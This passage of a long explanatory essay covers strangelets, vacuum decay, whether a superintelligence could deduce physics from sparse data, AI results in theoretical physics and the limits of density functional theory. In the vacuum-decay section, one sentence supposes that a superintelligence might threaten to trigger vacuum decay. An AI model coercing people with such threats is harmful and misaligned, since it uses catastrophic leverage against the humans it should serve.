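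Direct searches have also found nothing convincing. *Strange quark matter as dark matter* (2024) reports that the type of strangelet one experiment looked for makes up less than one part in 10¹⁶ of lunar soil. Two candidates from an early flight of the AMS particle detector were probably background events, since its much longer successor mission found none. *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025) lists other unsuccessful searches, including one at CERN that collided lead nuclei.

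### Decay of the vacuum

The masses of many particles depend on the Higgs field's value in empty space, and the present value may not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a small bubble in which the field has a lower-energy value could form and expand at almost the speed of light. Inside it, particles would have different properties, and atoms as we know them would no longer exist.

Predicting whether our vacuum could decay requires extrapolating the Standard Model far beyond any experiment. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the Higgs field's interaction with itself changes sign at around 10¹⁹ electronvolts. This would make our vacuum metastable, meaning it could decay but would probably last much longer than the present age of the universe. The result depends strongly on the top quark's mass. If that mass is below about 171.5 billion electronvolts,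 the vacuum is stable, and some measurements are within about one standard deviation of this value. Undiscovered particles could also change the result.

For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 per cent probability that our vacuum is metastable. Six answered 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

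They then estimated the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said there was no chance, while five put the probability at 90 per cent or more. The paper gives an average of 18.8 per cent, although the individual answers it describes imply an average of at least 25. Neither average is very informative when the experts are this divided. Those who thought it possible suggested using artificial black holes or accelerators as large as the Sun.

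Nobody could use vacuum decay as a technology and survive. A superintelligence might threaten to trigger it, but it could gain nothing from carrying out the threat unless it wanted to destroy everything within reach.

### What nature has already tried

Four of the eleven experts who said there was no chance argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, it would already have happened. Piet Hut and Martin Rees made the best-known version of this argument in 1983. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years, and if any of those collisions had destroyed the vacuum, we would not be here. Hut and Rees concluded that collisions between protons are safe up to at least 10²⁰ electronvolts. Jaffe and colleagues updated the figures and found that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC-like energies have occurred in the part of the universe that could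 have affected us by now.

| Event or threshold | Energy in electronvolts | Compared with an LHC collision |
|---|---|---|
| LHC collision | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Higgs field's self-interaction changes sign | about 10¹⁹ | 700,000 times |
| Natural proton collisions considered by Hut and Rees | 10²⁰ | 7 million times |
| Creation of two monopoles | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 trillion times |
| Planck energy, where quantum gravity should become strong | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 180 trillion times |

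The argument is harder to apply to vacuum decay, because observers can exist only where the vacuum has survived and would therefore find that it had survived even if decay were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by considering when the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes happen less than once every billion years.

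The Moon provides evidence about strange matter without this complication. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron in its surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies like those of accelerators that ran before RHIC, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

A natural collision can differ from an artificial one even at the same energy. Dar and colleagues, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered the possibility that strangelets form only in the middle of a collision and don't move along with either nucleus. In a natural collision on the Moon, one nucleus is at rest, so the strangelet would be moving fast and break apart in the soil. In a collider, the beams meet head-on, so the strangelet could come to rest intact.

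They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets from these collisions would eventually fall into stars and make them explode, and we see too few explosions for this to be common. Jaffe and colleagues point out that this argument also fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do damage on Earth, though they find such assumptions far-fetched. Kent examines the weaknesses of these limits in more detail in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

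The argument from cosmic rays is good evidence that a collider won't cause a disaster by accident. It is much weaker evidence about what someone could do on purpose. For example, cosmic rays make antiprotons all the time, but these soon escape or annihilate. Physicists at CERN have slowed antiprotons, trapped them and kept them for more than a year. Similarly, nature might produce an X particle now and then without any visible effect, while an engineer could collect trillions of them in a tank of deuterium.

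Natural processes have not produced every possible low-energy condition either. Physicists have cooled gases to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, colder than any known place in nature. The table shows that even the natural collisions Hut and Rees considered had only about 1/200,000 of the energy needed to make two monopoles, so those collisions provide no evidence about whether anyone could make monopoles.

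### Why has nobody visited?

Sceptics make a similar argument from the Fermi paradox. If nothing can travel faster than light, only civilisations that are close enough or started early enough could have reached us by now. Faster-than-light ships would bring many more civilisations within range, so the lack of visitors counts against such ships.

The absence of alien visitors is weak evidence about how fast ships can go, because there may be nobody out there to visit us. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord found that, given how little we know about the origin of life and intelligence, there is a substantial probability that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, we would have no visitors however fast ships can go. Even if other civilisations exist, they might stay at home or visit without our noticing.

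If the absence of alien visitors is half as likely in a universe that allows faster-than-light travel as in one that doesn't, then that absence should halve the odds you give to such travel being possible. A probability of one per cent would fall to about half a per cent. The experimental evidence for relativity is a much better reason to doubt that faster-than-light travel is possible.

The argument also applies only to ships that can go somewhere new. If faster-than-light travel required a device at both ends, and someone had to deliver the second device at less than the speed of light, civilisations would spread no faster than they would without it. The lack of visitors would then not be evidence against such travel. The argument also doesn't apply to new physics that is used only locally, because we could not see a distant power station that ran on monopoles.

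## Could a superintelligence discover new laws by reasoning alone?

Nobody can build a monopole reactor without monopoles, however well they understand the theory. Discovering the theory is a separate task, and some writers expect a superintelligence to do it mostly by thinking harder about existing data. If they are right, the lack of experiments at high energies would hinder a superintelligence much less than it hinders us.

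The best-known version of this idea comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, in which the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that transmits about one bit per second to Earth. After a month and a half, people have received roughly four million bits, which seem to form a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. People as brilliant as Einstein are common in this world, and its scientists work out that the pictures show objects moving in five-dimensional space.

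Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. It might prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". Three frames are needed to show that the apple is accelerating, since one shows only where it is and two show how fast it is moving.

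In a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal agrees that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from the first few frames, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. But later frames add less and less, and none shows what causes the acceleration. According to Newton, masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. The gravitational force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to assume that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lies outside the picture. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is on an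 accelerating spaceship.

titotal also admits to playing a trick on the reader. The post includes pictures of an apple and some grass, but both are computer graphics, and the software behind them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that deduced general relativity from these pictures would be wrong about the world they show.

The spaceship is a better idea than titotal suggests. Einstein's path to general relativity began with the thought that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, which physicists call the equivalence principle. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) treats general relativity as a discovery made from scarce data. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises the argument as being that Newton's physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began. So an AI that considered the spaceship might be on the right track. But Einstein also had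 special relativity, which came out of decades of experiments on electricity and light, and an AI could learn nothing about the speed of light from three frames of an apple.

### Short laws and large pictures

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the laws of physics take little space to write down, which titotal concedes, while pictures contain megabytes of data. One frame from a basic webcam holds about 7 million bits. A definition of general relativity starting from elementary mathematics might fill a few pages, or roughly 100,000 bits. In principle, a single frame has more than enough capacity to pick out one theory of that length.

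Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every theory a computer could run. A theory that takes n bits to write starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter theories start with more weight. Each observation then shifts weight towards the theories that predicted it best.

However, most of the bits in a picture describe things like the apple's skin and the lighting. A bit helps to decide between two theories only if they give it different probabilities, and Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost exactly the same pictures. Near the surface of a planet, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about

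GM/(rc²)

where G is the strength of gravity, M is the planet's mass, r is its radius and c is the speed of light. For the Earth, this comes to 7 parts in 10¹⁰. Over a fall of one metre, the two theories therefore disagree about the apple's position by about 0.7 nanometres. If the webcam spreads that metre over 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, which is more than a million times as large. Yudkowsky's three frames would show even less. At 30 frames per second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third, and over that distance the theories disagree by a fraction of an atom's width.

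More video would help only very slowly. Suppose the AI can locate the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre, its errors are random, and it already knows exactly what Newton's theory predicts. It would have to watch about 30 billion one-metre falls to gain one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds in favour of general relativity. If general relativity takes only 100 bits more to write than Newton's theory, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. At one fall per second, the AI would need about 90,000 years to reach even odds. In practice it would probably never reach them, because it would have to learn the strength of gravity from the same video, and a slightly different value would remove nearly all of the difference between the two theories' predictions.

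Real machines can't carry out Solomonoff induction. There are about 10³⁰ possible theories just 100 bits long, and some of the programs that encode them run forever, with no general way to tell which. A superintelligence would need good judgement about which theories to try, as human physicists do.

### Considering a theory and confirming it

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says the AI would consider general relativity, while titotal mainly attacks the stronger claim that it would have good reason to think the theory likely. The weaker claim could well be true. Bernhard Riemann had no evidence that space was curved when he developed the geometry that Einstein later used, and a superintelligence might explore such possibilities routinely.

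An AI that merely has the right theory on a long list can't yet rely on it to build anything. But it can work out where the theories on its list disagree by enough to measure. For general relativity, there are much better places to look than a falling apple. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

| What to observe | How Einstein's prediction differs from Newton's |
|---|---|
| An apple after a one-metre fall | 0.7 nanometres |
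| The slow turning of Mercury's orbit | 43 arcseconds per century |
| Starlight that grazes the Sun | bends by 1.75 arcseconds instead of about 0.87 |
| A clock on a GPS satellite | gains about 38 microseconds per day |

The GPS figure includes the effect of the satellite's speed as well as gravity. In 2010, physicists in Colorado measured gravity's effect on time using two clocks whose heights differed by only a third of a metre. Gravity there is as weak as it is around the apple. They succeeded because they had extremely accurate clocks, and no length of webcam footage could have replaced those.

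A real superintelligence would start with far more than a webcam, as titotal acknowledges. It could read every published experimental result. The characters in Yudkowsky's story do the same once they get access to the aliens' internet, and they learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. So it makes more sense to ask how much a superintelligence could learn from all of our existing data, and how quickly it could get any other data it needed.

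### Can thinking replace experiments?

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip would still take 72 minutes, and no car could get it below the hour spent shopping. For the same reason, minds that think a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

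Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the need for experiments is a weaker limit than it seems, because better thinkers need fewer and quicker experiments. Old data may already contain the answer. Many quick, unreliable tests may replace one slow, reliable test. A researcher can also run several tests at once and untangle the results afterwards, or order one bacterium that makes many drugs instead of ordering each drug separately. And engineers who can't decide between theories can sometimes build a device that works either way. They say GPS engineers did this by giving the satellites one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't.

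Their main historical example is general relativity. They write that the theory went untested on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. In their view, the delay did not hold up real progress, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory did not.

The figure of eight years fits a prediction Einstein published in 1911, eight years before the 1919 eclipse, about how much the Sun bends starlight. It doesn't fit his finished theory, which he completed in November 1915, only three and a half years before that eclipse. The 1911 prediction was about half the correct size. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to test it during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War broke out and they could not make the observations. Einstein found the correct value when he completed his theory.

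This history partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Einstein corrected his prediction by reasoning, without waiting for another eclipse. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, so for 56 years physicists had data that favoured general relativity but not the theory itself. A superintelligence might have shortened that gap greatly. But Einstein's 1911 prediction also came from reasoning, and it was wrong by a factor of two, with no measurement at the time to reveal the error to anyone who relied on it.

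Yudkowsky and Soares also say that counting only new observations as evidence is a crutch for people who fool themselves with hindsight. That seems right about Mercury's orbit. General relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to match the orbit, so the match was strong evidence even though the data were old. But an AI that tries trillions of theories will find some that fit old data by luck, so it has to favour simple theories or hold back some of the data as a test. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story hold data back by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows of a picture, then checking how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

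Physicists have sometimes predicted particles by reasoning before experiments found them. Dirac's equation for the electron led him to predict antimatter before anyone had identified it, and theorists described the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before the LHC found it. But the simplest grand unified theory, from 1974, also seemed very elegant, and experiments in the 1980s ruled it out because protons did not decay as quickly as it predicted. Lists of successful predictions tend to leave out such failures. Testing a prediction can also be slow. Physicists spent much of the 48 years before the Higgs discovery building machines with enough energy to make the particle, and faster thinking would have shortened only some of that work.

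### When the data do not decide

Old data on Mercury's orbit could decide between Newton's and Einstein's theories because the two predicted measurably different orbits. Existing data do not distinguish between theories of quantum gravity in this way. By treating general relativity as an effective field theory, physicists have calculated the first quantum correction to Newton's law. For two objects a distance r apart, the correction is about (L/r)² of the Newtonian value, where L is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. At a distance of one micrometre, that is about 3 parts in 10⁵⁸. The correction that was far too small to see in the video of the apple is more than 10⁴⁸ times larger. Even measuring the quantum correction would do little to distinguish between theories, because every deeper theory that reduces to ordinary quantum general relativity at low energies predicts the same value.

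A superintelligence could still eliminate theories that contradict themselves, which can narrow the options considerably. In the 1960s, Weinberg and others showed that if gravity has a massless carrier particle of the type physicists expect, quantum mechanics and special relativity almost require gravity to follow general relativity at low energies. If only one theory of quantum gravity is fully consistent, a superintelligence might identify it by reasoning alone, though it would still be relying on quantum mechanics and relativity, which people learned from experiments. If several theories are consistent, it would need new data to tell which one describes our universe.

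Astronomers have many observations of dark matter's gravity, but these are consistent with particles whose possible masses differ by dozens of powers of ten. Better reasoning about the same observations might narrow the range, but an AI would probably need a detector to find out what the particles are.

### What AI has done in theoretical physics

AI systems have become very good at the calculations physicists do. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported that AI systems mostly failed to solve its research-level problems. In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, for less than three dollars each on average. Experts from many areas of physics supplied the problems, and a leading specialist could typically solve one in a day or less. Astra still solved 46 without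 internet access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the research literature.

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the physicists at first thought the model had solved nearly 90 per cent of the problems. When they gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in those solutions. The experts checked and agreed. The only problem it failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, which no other model solved either.

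Chandra and colleagues call the problems in their collection "turn-the-crank", meaning that they extend a known result by known methods. One requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. They say AI agents working on their own have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A physicist also has to choose a question worth asking, turn it into a calculation, and switch to a related question if the first proves too hard. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, today's agents are poor at these tasks, but the group has not measured this and says other researchers may have found otherwise.

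Physicists who supply the questions already get a lot of help. According to Kagan-Kans, Edward Witten and Juan Maldacena, two of the most eminent theorists alive, have both credited AI models in recent papers. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, used a system based on Google's Gemini to find exact formulas for the gravitational waves that cosmic strings would emit. (Cosmic strings are hypothetical thread-like objects left over from the early universe.)

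Some of this work concerns gravity and string theory. For *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* (2026), ChatGPT 6.1 Sol Ultra supplied most of the core proof strategy but left many steps unjustified, and the human physicists supplied the missing justifications. The main idea of *A local action for Kodaira–Spencer gravity* (2026) came from a human, who then worked out almost everything else with Claude Opus 5.5.

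The most ambitious attempt, Chandrasekaran's *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, appeared in late November 2026 and proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. Chandrasekaran developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the units of text that language models process). A central result is that a limited region of space and time has only finitely many independent quantum states. Chandrasekaran derives this from a "gravitational clock", which measures how far light travels along the region's boundary. Gravitational waves distort the light's paths and increase the reading, so a limit on the reading should also limit which states are possible.

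Within a week, Mogni (2026) argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that Chandrasekaran had not established this result. Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and the clock includes those fluctuations. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni shows that they become stronger at finer scales and eventually push the lowest possible reading above any limit, which leaves no states. With the fluctuations subtracted, an approximate version of the clock allows infinitely many states under certain assumptions. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory avoids both problems.

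In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026), a physicist who works on a rival approach, reaches a similar verdict. He asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to theories of this type and check whether Chandrasekaran had overcome them. The agents listed 21 and concluded that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check all of their work, but he is confident that Chandrasekaran has not established the theory. He also objects that the proof that there are finitely many states assumes something equivalent to its conclusion.

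Oppenheim contrasts this with mathematics, where AI systems have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line with a program called Lean, but physicists have no equivalent for a new theory. He suggests checking whether a theory gives the right entropy for black holes by counting their states, has the same symmetry as general relativity, and reduces to general relativity when quantum effects are negligible. A theory could pass all three checks and still be wrong about nature. Chandrasekaran names a further test, a full calculation of how two gravitons scatter off each other, but leaves it for future work. Even that would mainly test the theory's consistency, because no experiment can yet measure such a collision.

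No AI has yet found a fundamental law that experiments have confirmed. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. It gives examples of AI making the first two kinds of discovery, but its table has only a question mark for new frameworks.

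This absence doesn't show that AI can't discover new laws, because humans have had little success lately either. The last widely accepted discoveries that forced physicists to extend their basic theories came from observations in 1998, which showed that neutrinos have mass and that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Since then, thousands of physicists have proposed new particles and forces, but experiments have not confirmed any of them.

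### Testing AI on old discoveries

Because new laws are so hard to confirm, researchers can instead test whether an AI could have found an old one. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose giving an AI only knowledge from before a major breakthrough and seeing whether it makes the same discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test, in which an AI with only pre-1905 knowledge would try to discover special relativity. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, he said that current systems "clearly can't" pass it.

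An ordinary language model can't take this test fairly because it has already read about Einstein. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing from after a certain date does not reliably remove its later knowledge. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from history, including relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, and the researchers made up two more. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names. When the researchers disguised the names, it scored 48 per cent, about the same as guessing, but it still got relativity right every time because it could recognise the theory from its equations.

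To avoid this problem, some researchers train models from scratch on old texts. Michael Hla built one with 3.3 billion parameters, called GPT-1900. AI Productivity reports that he trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, trained it further on some 2,600 physics texts, and filtered out references to later physics. He then showed it the experimental results that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. According to Mentat, the model produced flashes of the right physics but no genuine derivation.

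Even those flashes are hard to interpret. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) points out that GPT-1900 learned to answer questions by training on responses written by modern language models, which could have contained hints. The test also presents the puzzling experiments and leaves out thousands of ordinary ones, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves which results mattered.

The failure is not strong evidence either, because these models are weak in general. Even the largest historical models tested in *A Language Model from 1913* correctly recall only a modest share of events from before their cutoff dates. Zahavy gives a more principled reason to expect failure, arguing that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction but lack a way to invent new explanations. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* reports that he attributes Einstein's leap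 to imagining what a person in a falling lift would experience, which a model without a body might be unable to do. That may be a weakness in current systems, but it doesn't obviously apply to every possible AI. A machine could simulate a falling lift, and physicists had already found by measurement that different materials fall equally fast, so the clue was available in data as well as in bodily experience.

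One of the largest historical models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. It isn't suitable for the Einstein test because relativity and the basics of quantum mechanics were already known by then. But its training data end before the discovery of the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission in 1938. Researchers could give the published measurements of atomic nuclei to a more capable model with the same cutoff and ask it whether anything could release the energy of nuclei on a large scale. This would be a closer test of whether an AI could foresee a technology that depends on undiscovered particles and forces.

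## Why does matter surprise us when its laws are known?

Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws of chemistry were known but the equations were too complicated to solve. In the next sentence (reproduced on a University of Rochester course page), he called for approximate methods that could explain the main features of complex atomic systems "without too much computation". Chemists and physicists have been developing such methods ever since. Any AI can look up the laws of everyday matter in a textbook, so a superintelligence's advantage here would depend mostly on how well it could work out their consequences.

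### The many-electron problem

Electrons in a molecule or solid obey the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. It would be fairly easy to solve if each electron moved independently. But electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. Physicists therefore need a separate amplitude for every possible arrangement of the electrons, which is known as the many-electron problem.

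The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Suppose a physicist describes their positions on a coarse grid with 10 points in each of the three dimensions. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million joint arrangements, and 28 have

1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

That is about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the physicist would have to store a number for each arrangement before solving anything. Electrons are identical, so swapping two of them doesn't create a new arrangement, but this only cuts the total to about 10⁵⁴, which is still thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

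This calculation rules out only the crudest method. Most of the arrangements are very unlikely, and chemists have found ways to leave out the ones that barely matter. Their standard method for accurate work first treats the electrons as independent, then adds corrections for the way they avoid each other in pairs and threes. For many small molecules, it gives energies within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) of experiment, roughly one per cent of the energy of a carbon bond. But the time it takes grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long.

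Chemists say a calculation has "chemical accuracy" if its error is 1 kcal/mol or less. They need this accuracy because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules have to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of more than 4,000.

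### Replacing the electrons with their density

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that physicists can find the lowest energy of a system of electrons from the electrons' density alone, meaning how much electron there is at each point in space. On the coarse grid above, the density takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. This is the basis of density functional theory, or DFT. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, write the lowest energy as

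E₀ = the minimum over all densities ρ of (V[ρ] + F[ρ])

V is the electrons' energy from outside influences, such as the pull of the nuclei, and is easy to calculate. F is the energy from the electrons' motion and their repulsion from one another, and it is called the universal functional because it is the same for every molecule and material. A chemist who could calculate F quickly and exactly could find the energy of water, steel or a protein by trying different densities until the total stopped falling.

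Hohenberg and Kohn's proof gives no practical way to calculate F. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham split it into large parts that are easy to calculate and a smaller remainder, the exchange-correlation functional, which chemists have had to approximate ever since. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density.

LDA is fast, but it is bad at predicting band gaps. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. A costlier method called GW calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron while allowing for how the others rearrange themselves. In their textbook forms, the time for LDA grows as the cube of the number of electrons and the time for GW as the fourth power. If a small supercomputer needs one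 minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons and 100 minutes for a GW calculation, larger systems take this long:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The last figure is already out of date. In 2020 a team in the United States ran GW calculations with more than 10,000 electrons in minutes, using improved algorithms and a supercomputer with over 27,000 graphics processors.

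Accuracy has been harder to improve than speed. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, LDA often got band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. The most elaborate version of GW did much better, but was still off by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. Physicists have since reduced these errors by including effects the 2006 version left out, but no method guarantees an accuracy of one per cent for any new material.

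### What machine learning has changed

Chemists have written hundreds of exchange-correlation functionals by hand, and the accurate ones have usually been slow. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Skala, a functional learned by a neural network. The team trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated with slow methods that achieve chemical accuracy. Fast functionals normally use only information about the electrons at a single point. Skala also combines information from different points around each atom, which roughly halves its error and adds little computation.

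On a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol. The best of the slower functionals in the comparison scores 3.2, and the best of the other fast ones scores 5.6. The most striking improvement is for artificial molecules, odd combinations of atoms that chemists generated to test their methods. Skala's average error there is 2.6 kcal/mol, while none of the other functionals in the comparison gets below 14. However, Skala's training data included similarly odd structures, so this was not a test on wholly unfamiliar molecules.

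A better test is how Skala performs where it has no training data. Luise and colleagues also used it to predict the energy needed to pull each of 200 small molecules apart into atoms. For 183 of them, its average error was 0.92 kcal/mol, which counts as chemical accuracy. In the other 17, several arrangements of the electrons matter about equally, so the usual starting point of independent electrons fails. Skala had no training data for breaking up molecules like these. Its average error across all 200 was 1.23 kcal/mol, which implies an average of about 4.6 kcal/mol for these 17, five times as large as for the rest.

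Solids are another step away from Skala's training data, which covered only atoms and molecules. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tests Skala on crystals without retraining it. Skala predicted the relative energies of different forms of ice very well. Its average error on the band gaps of 15 materials was 0.43 electronvolts, similar to that of much slower functionals but large compared with silicon's band gap of 1.1 electronvolts. It also consistently underestimated the distance between atoms in crystals. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) notes that an earlier machine-learned functional, DM21, sometimes failed to reach any answer for molecules containing metals such as iron.

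Industrial chemistry often involves molecules reacting on a metal surface. These reactions are hard to calculate because methods that suit the molecule tend not to suit the metal. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (Abdallah, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that different approximations can give predicted rates of production for ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, that differ by up to a factor of 100. Even predicting where a single carbon monoxide molecule sits on platinum has been a famous puzzle. Standard fast functionals put it in a hollow between platinum atoms, but in experiments it sits on top of one.

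Abdallah and colleagues built a functional that gets this right. They had less data for solids than Luise and colleagues had for molecules, so they relied more on known physics, such as how the energy must change when the electrons are squeezed together. When they removed all data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set, the functional still correctly predicted where the molecule attaches and how strongly it sticks. A superintelligence would need predictions like this for materials it had never seen. But the researchers already knew the correct answer when they chose this test, whereas an inventor working on a new catalyst would not know whether to trust the result.

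Other researchers train AI models to predict the energy of a group of atoms directly from their positions, without calculating what the electrons do. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) presents a dataset from Meta with more than 140 million DFT calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took billions of hours of processor time. The models in *UMA* (2025) were trained partly on this dataset. *Zatom-2* (2026) describes a similar dataset for materials, with about 118 million calculations covering 89 elements. It includes many structures with their atoms pushed far out of place.

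These models are far faster than DFT, so they can search many more candidates. But they are trained to reproduce DFT's results, including its errors. Meta's dataset uses the slower functional that Skala narrowly beats, so even a model that reproduced the data perfectly would miss chemical accuracy on many problems.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer avoids the storage problem because it is itself a quantum system. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of two states, so 280 qubits have about 2 × 10⁸⁴ amplitudes, enough for the salt example, without anyone having to write them down. But each measurement gives only one result, not all the amplitudes, so programmers have to find a procedure that makes the result they want likely.

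Quantum computers have started to do useful work on materials. In July 2026, IBM and the company Algorithmiq announced that they had used one to simulate a material with an uneven structure, in a calculation that ordinary computers cannot check (IBM, 2026). *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reports three experiments in which IBM's machines outpaced ordinary computers on useful problems. The scientists have challenged others to prove them wrong.

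The figures for biological molecules are easier to misread. Qué!'s *Unos ordenadores cuánticos simulan su molécula más grande con ayuda clásica* (2026) reports that two quantum computers and two supercomputers simulated a complex of 12,635 atoms, forty times the previous record for quantum hardware. But as CBINEWS's *量子计算借力AI加速落地，已经有公司开始用了* (2026) explains, ordinary computers in such projects pick out the most important fragments of a large molecule, and a quantum computer simulates only those in detail. Lara Jehi of the Cleveland Clinic, which ran the simulation, says medical uses will need about a million atoms and expects to get there within a year or two. By November 2026 researchers had used a quantum computer for part of a simulation of more than a million atoms, although Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, calls it "not quite a quantum triumph yet".

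### What the hardness theorems rule out

Schuch and Verstraete proved that even a superintelligence with a large quantum computer is very unlikely to be able to solve the many-electron problem completely. Their result concerns a class of problems called QMA. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed answer to a QMA problem if the answer is supplied as a suitable quantum state, but finding the answer may take exponentially long. A problem is QMA-hard if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in the class.

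The proof shows that calculating the universal functional F is QMA-hard:

1. It starts with a grid of tiny quantum magnets that push and pull on their neighbours in complicated ways. Other researchers had already proved that finding the lowest energy of such a grid is QMA-hard.
2. Extra magnets, each held in a strong magnetic field, allow a grid with only simple interactions to imitate the complicated one.
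3. Electrons can imitate the simple grid. They do so in the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other when two share a site.
4. Anyone who could calculate F quickly could find the lowest energy of these electrons by repeatedly adjusting the density, and would therefore have solved the original problem.

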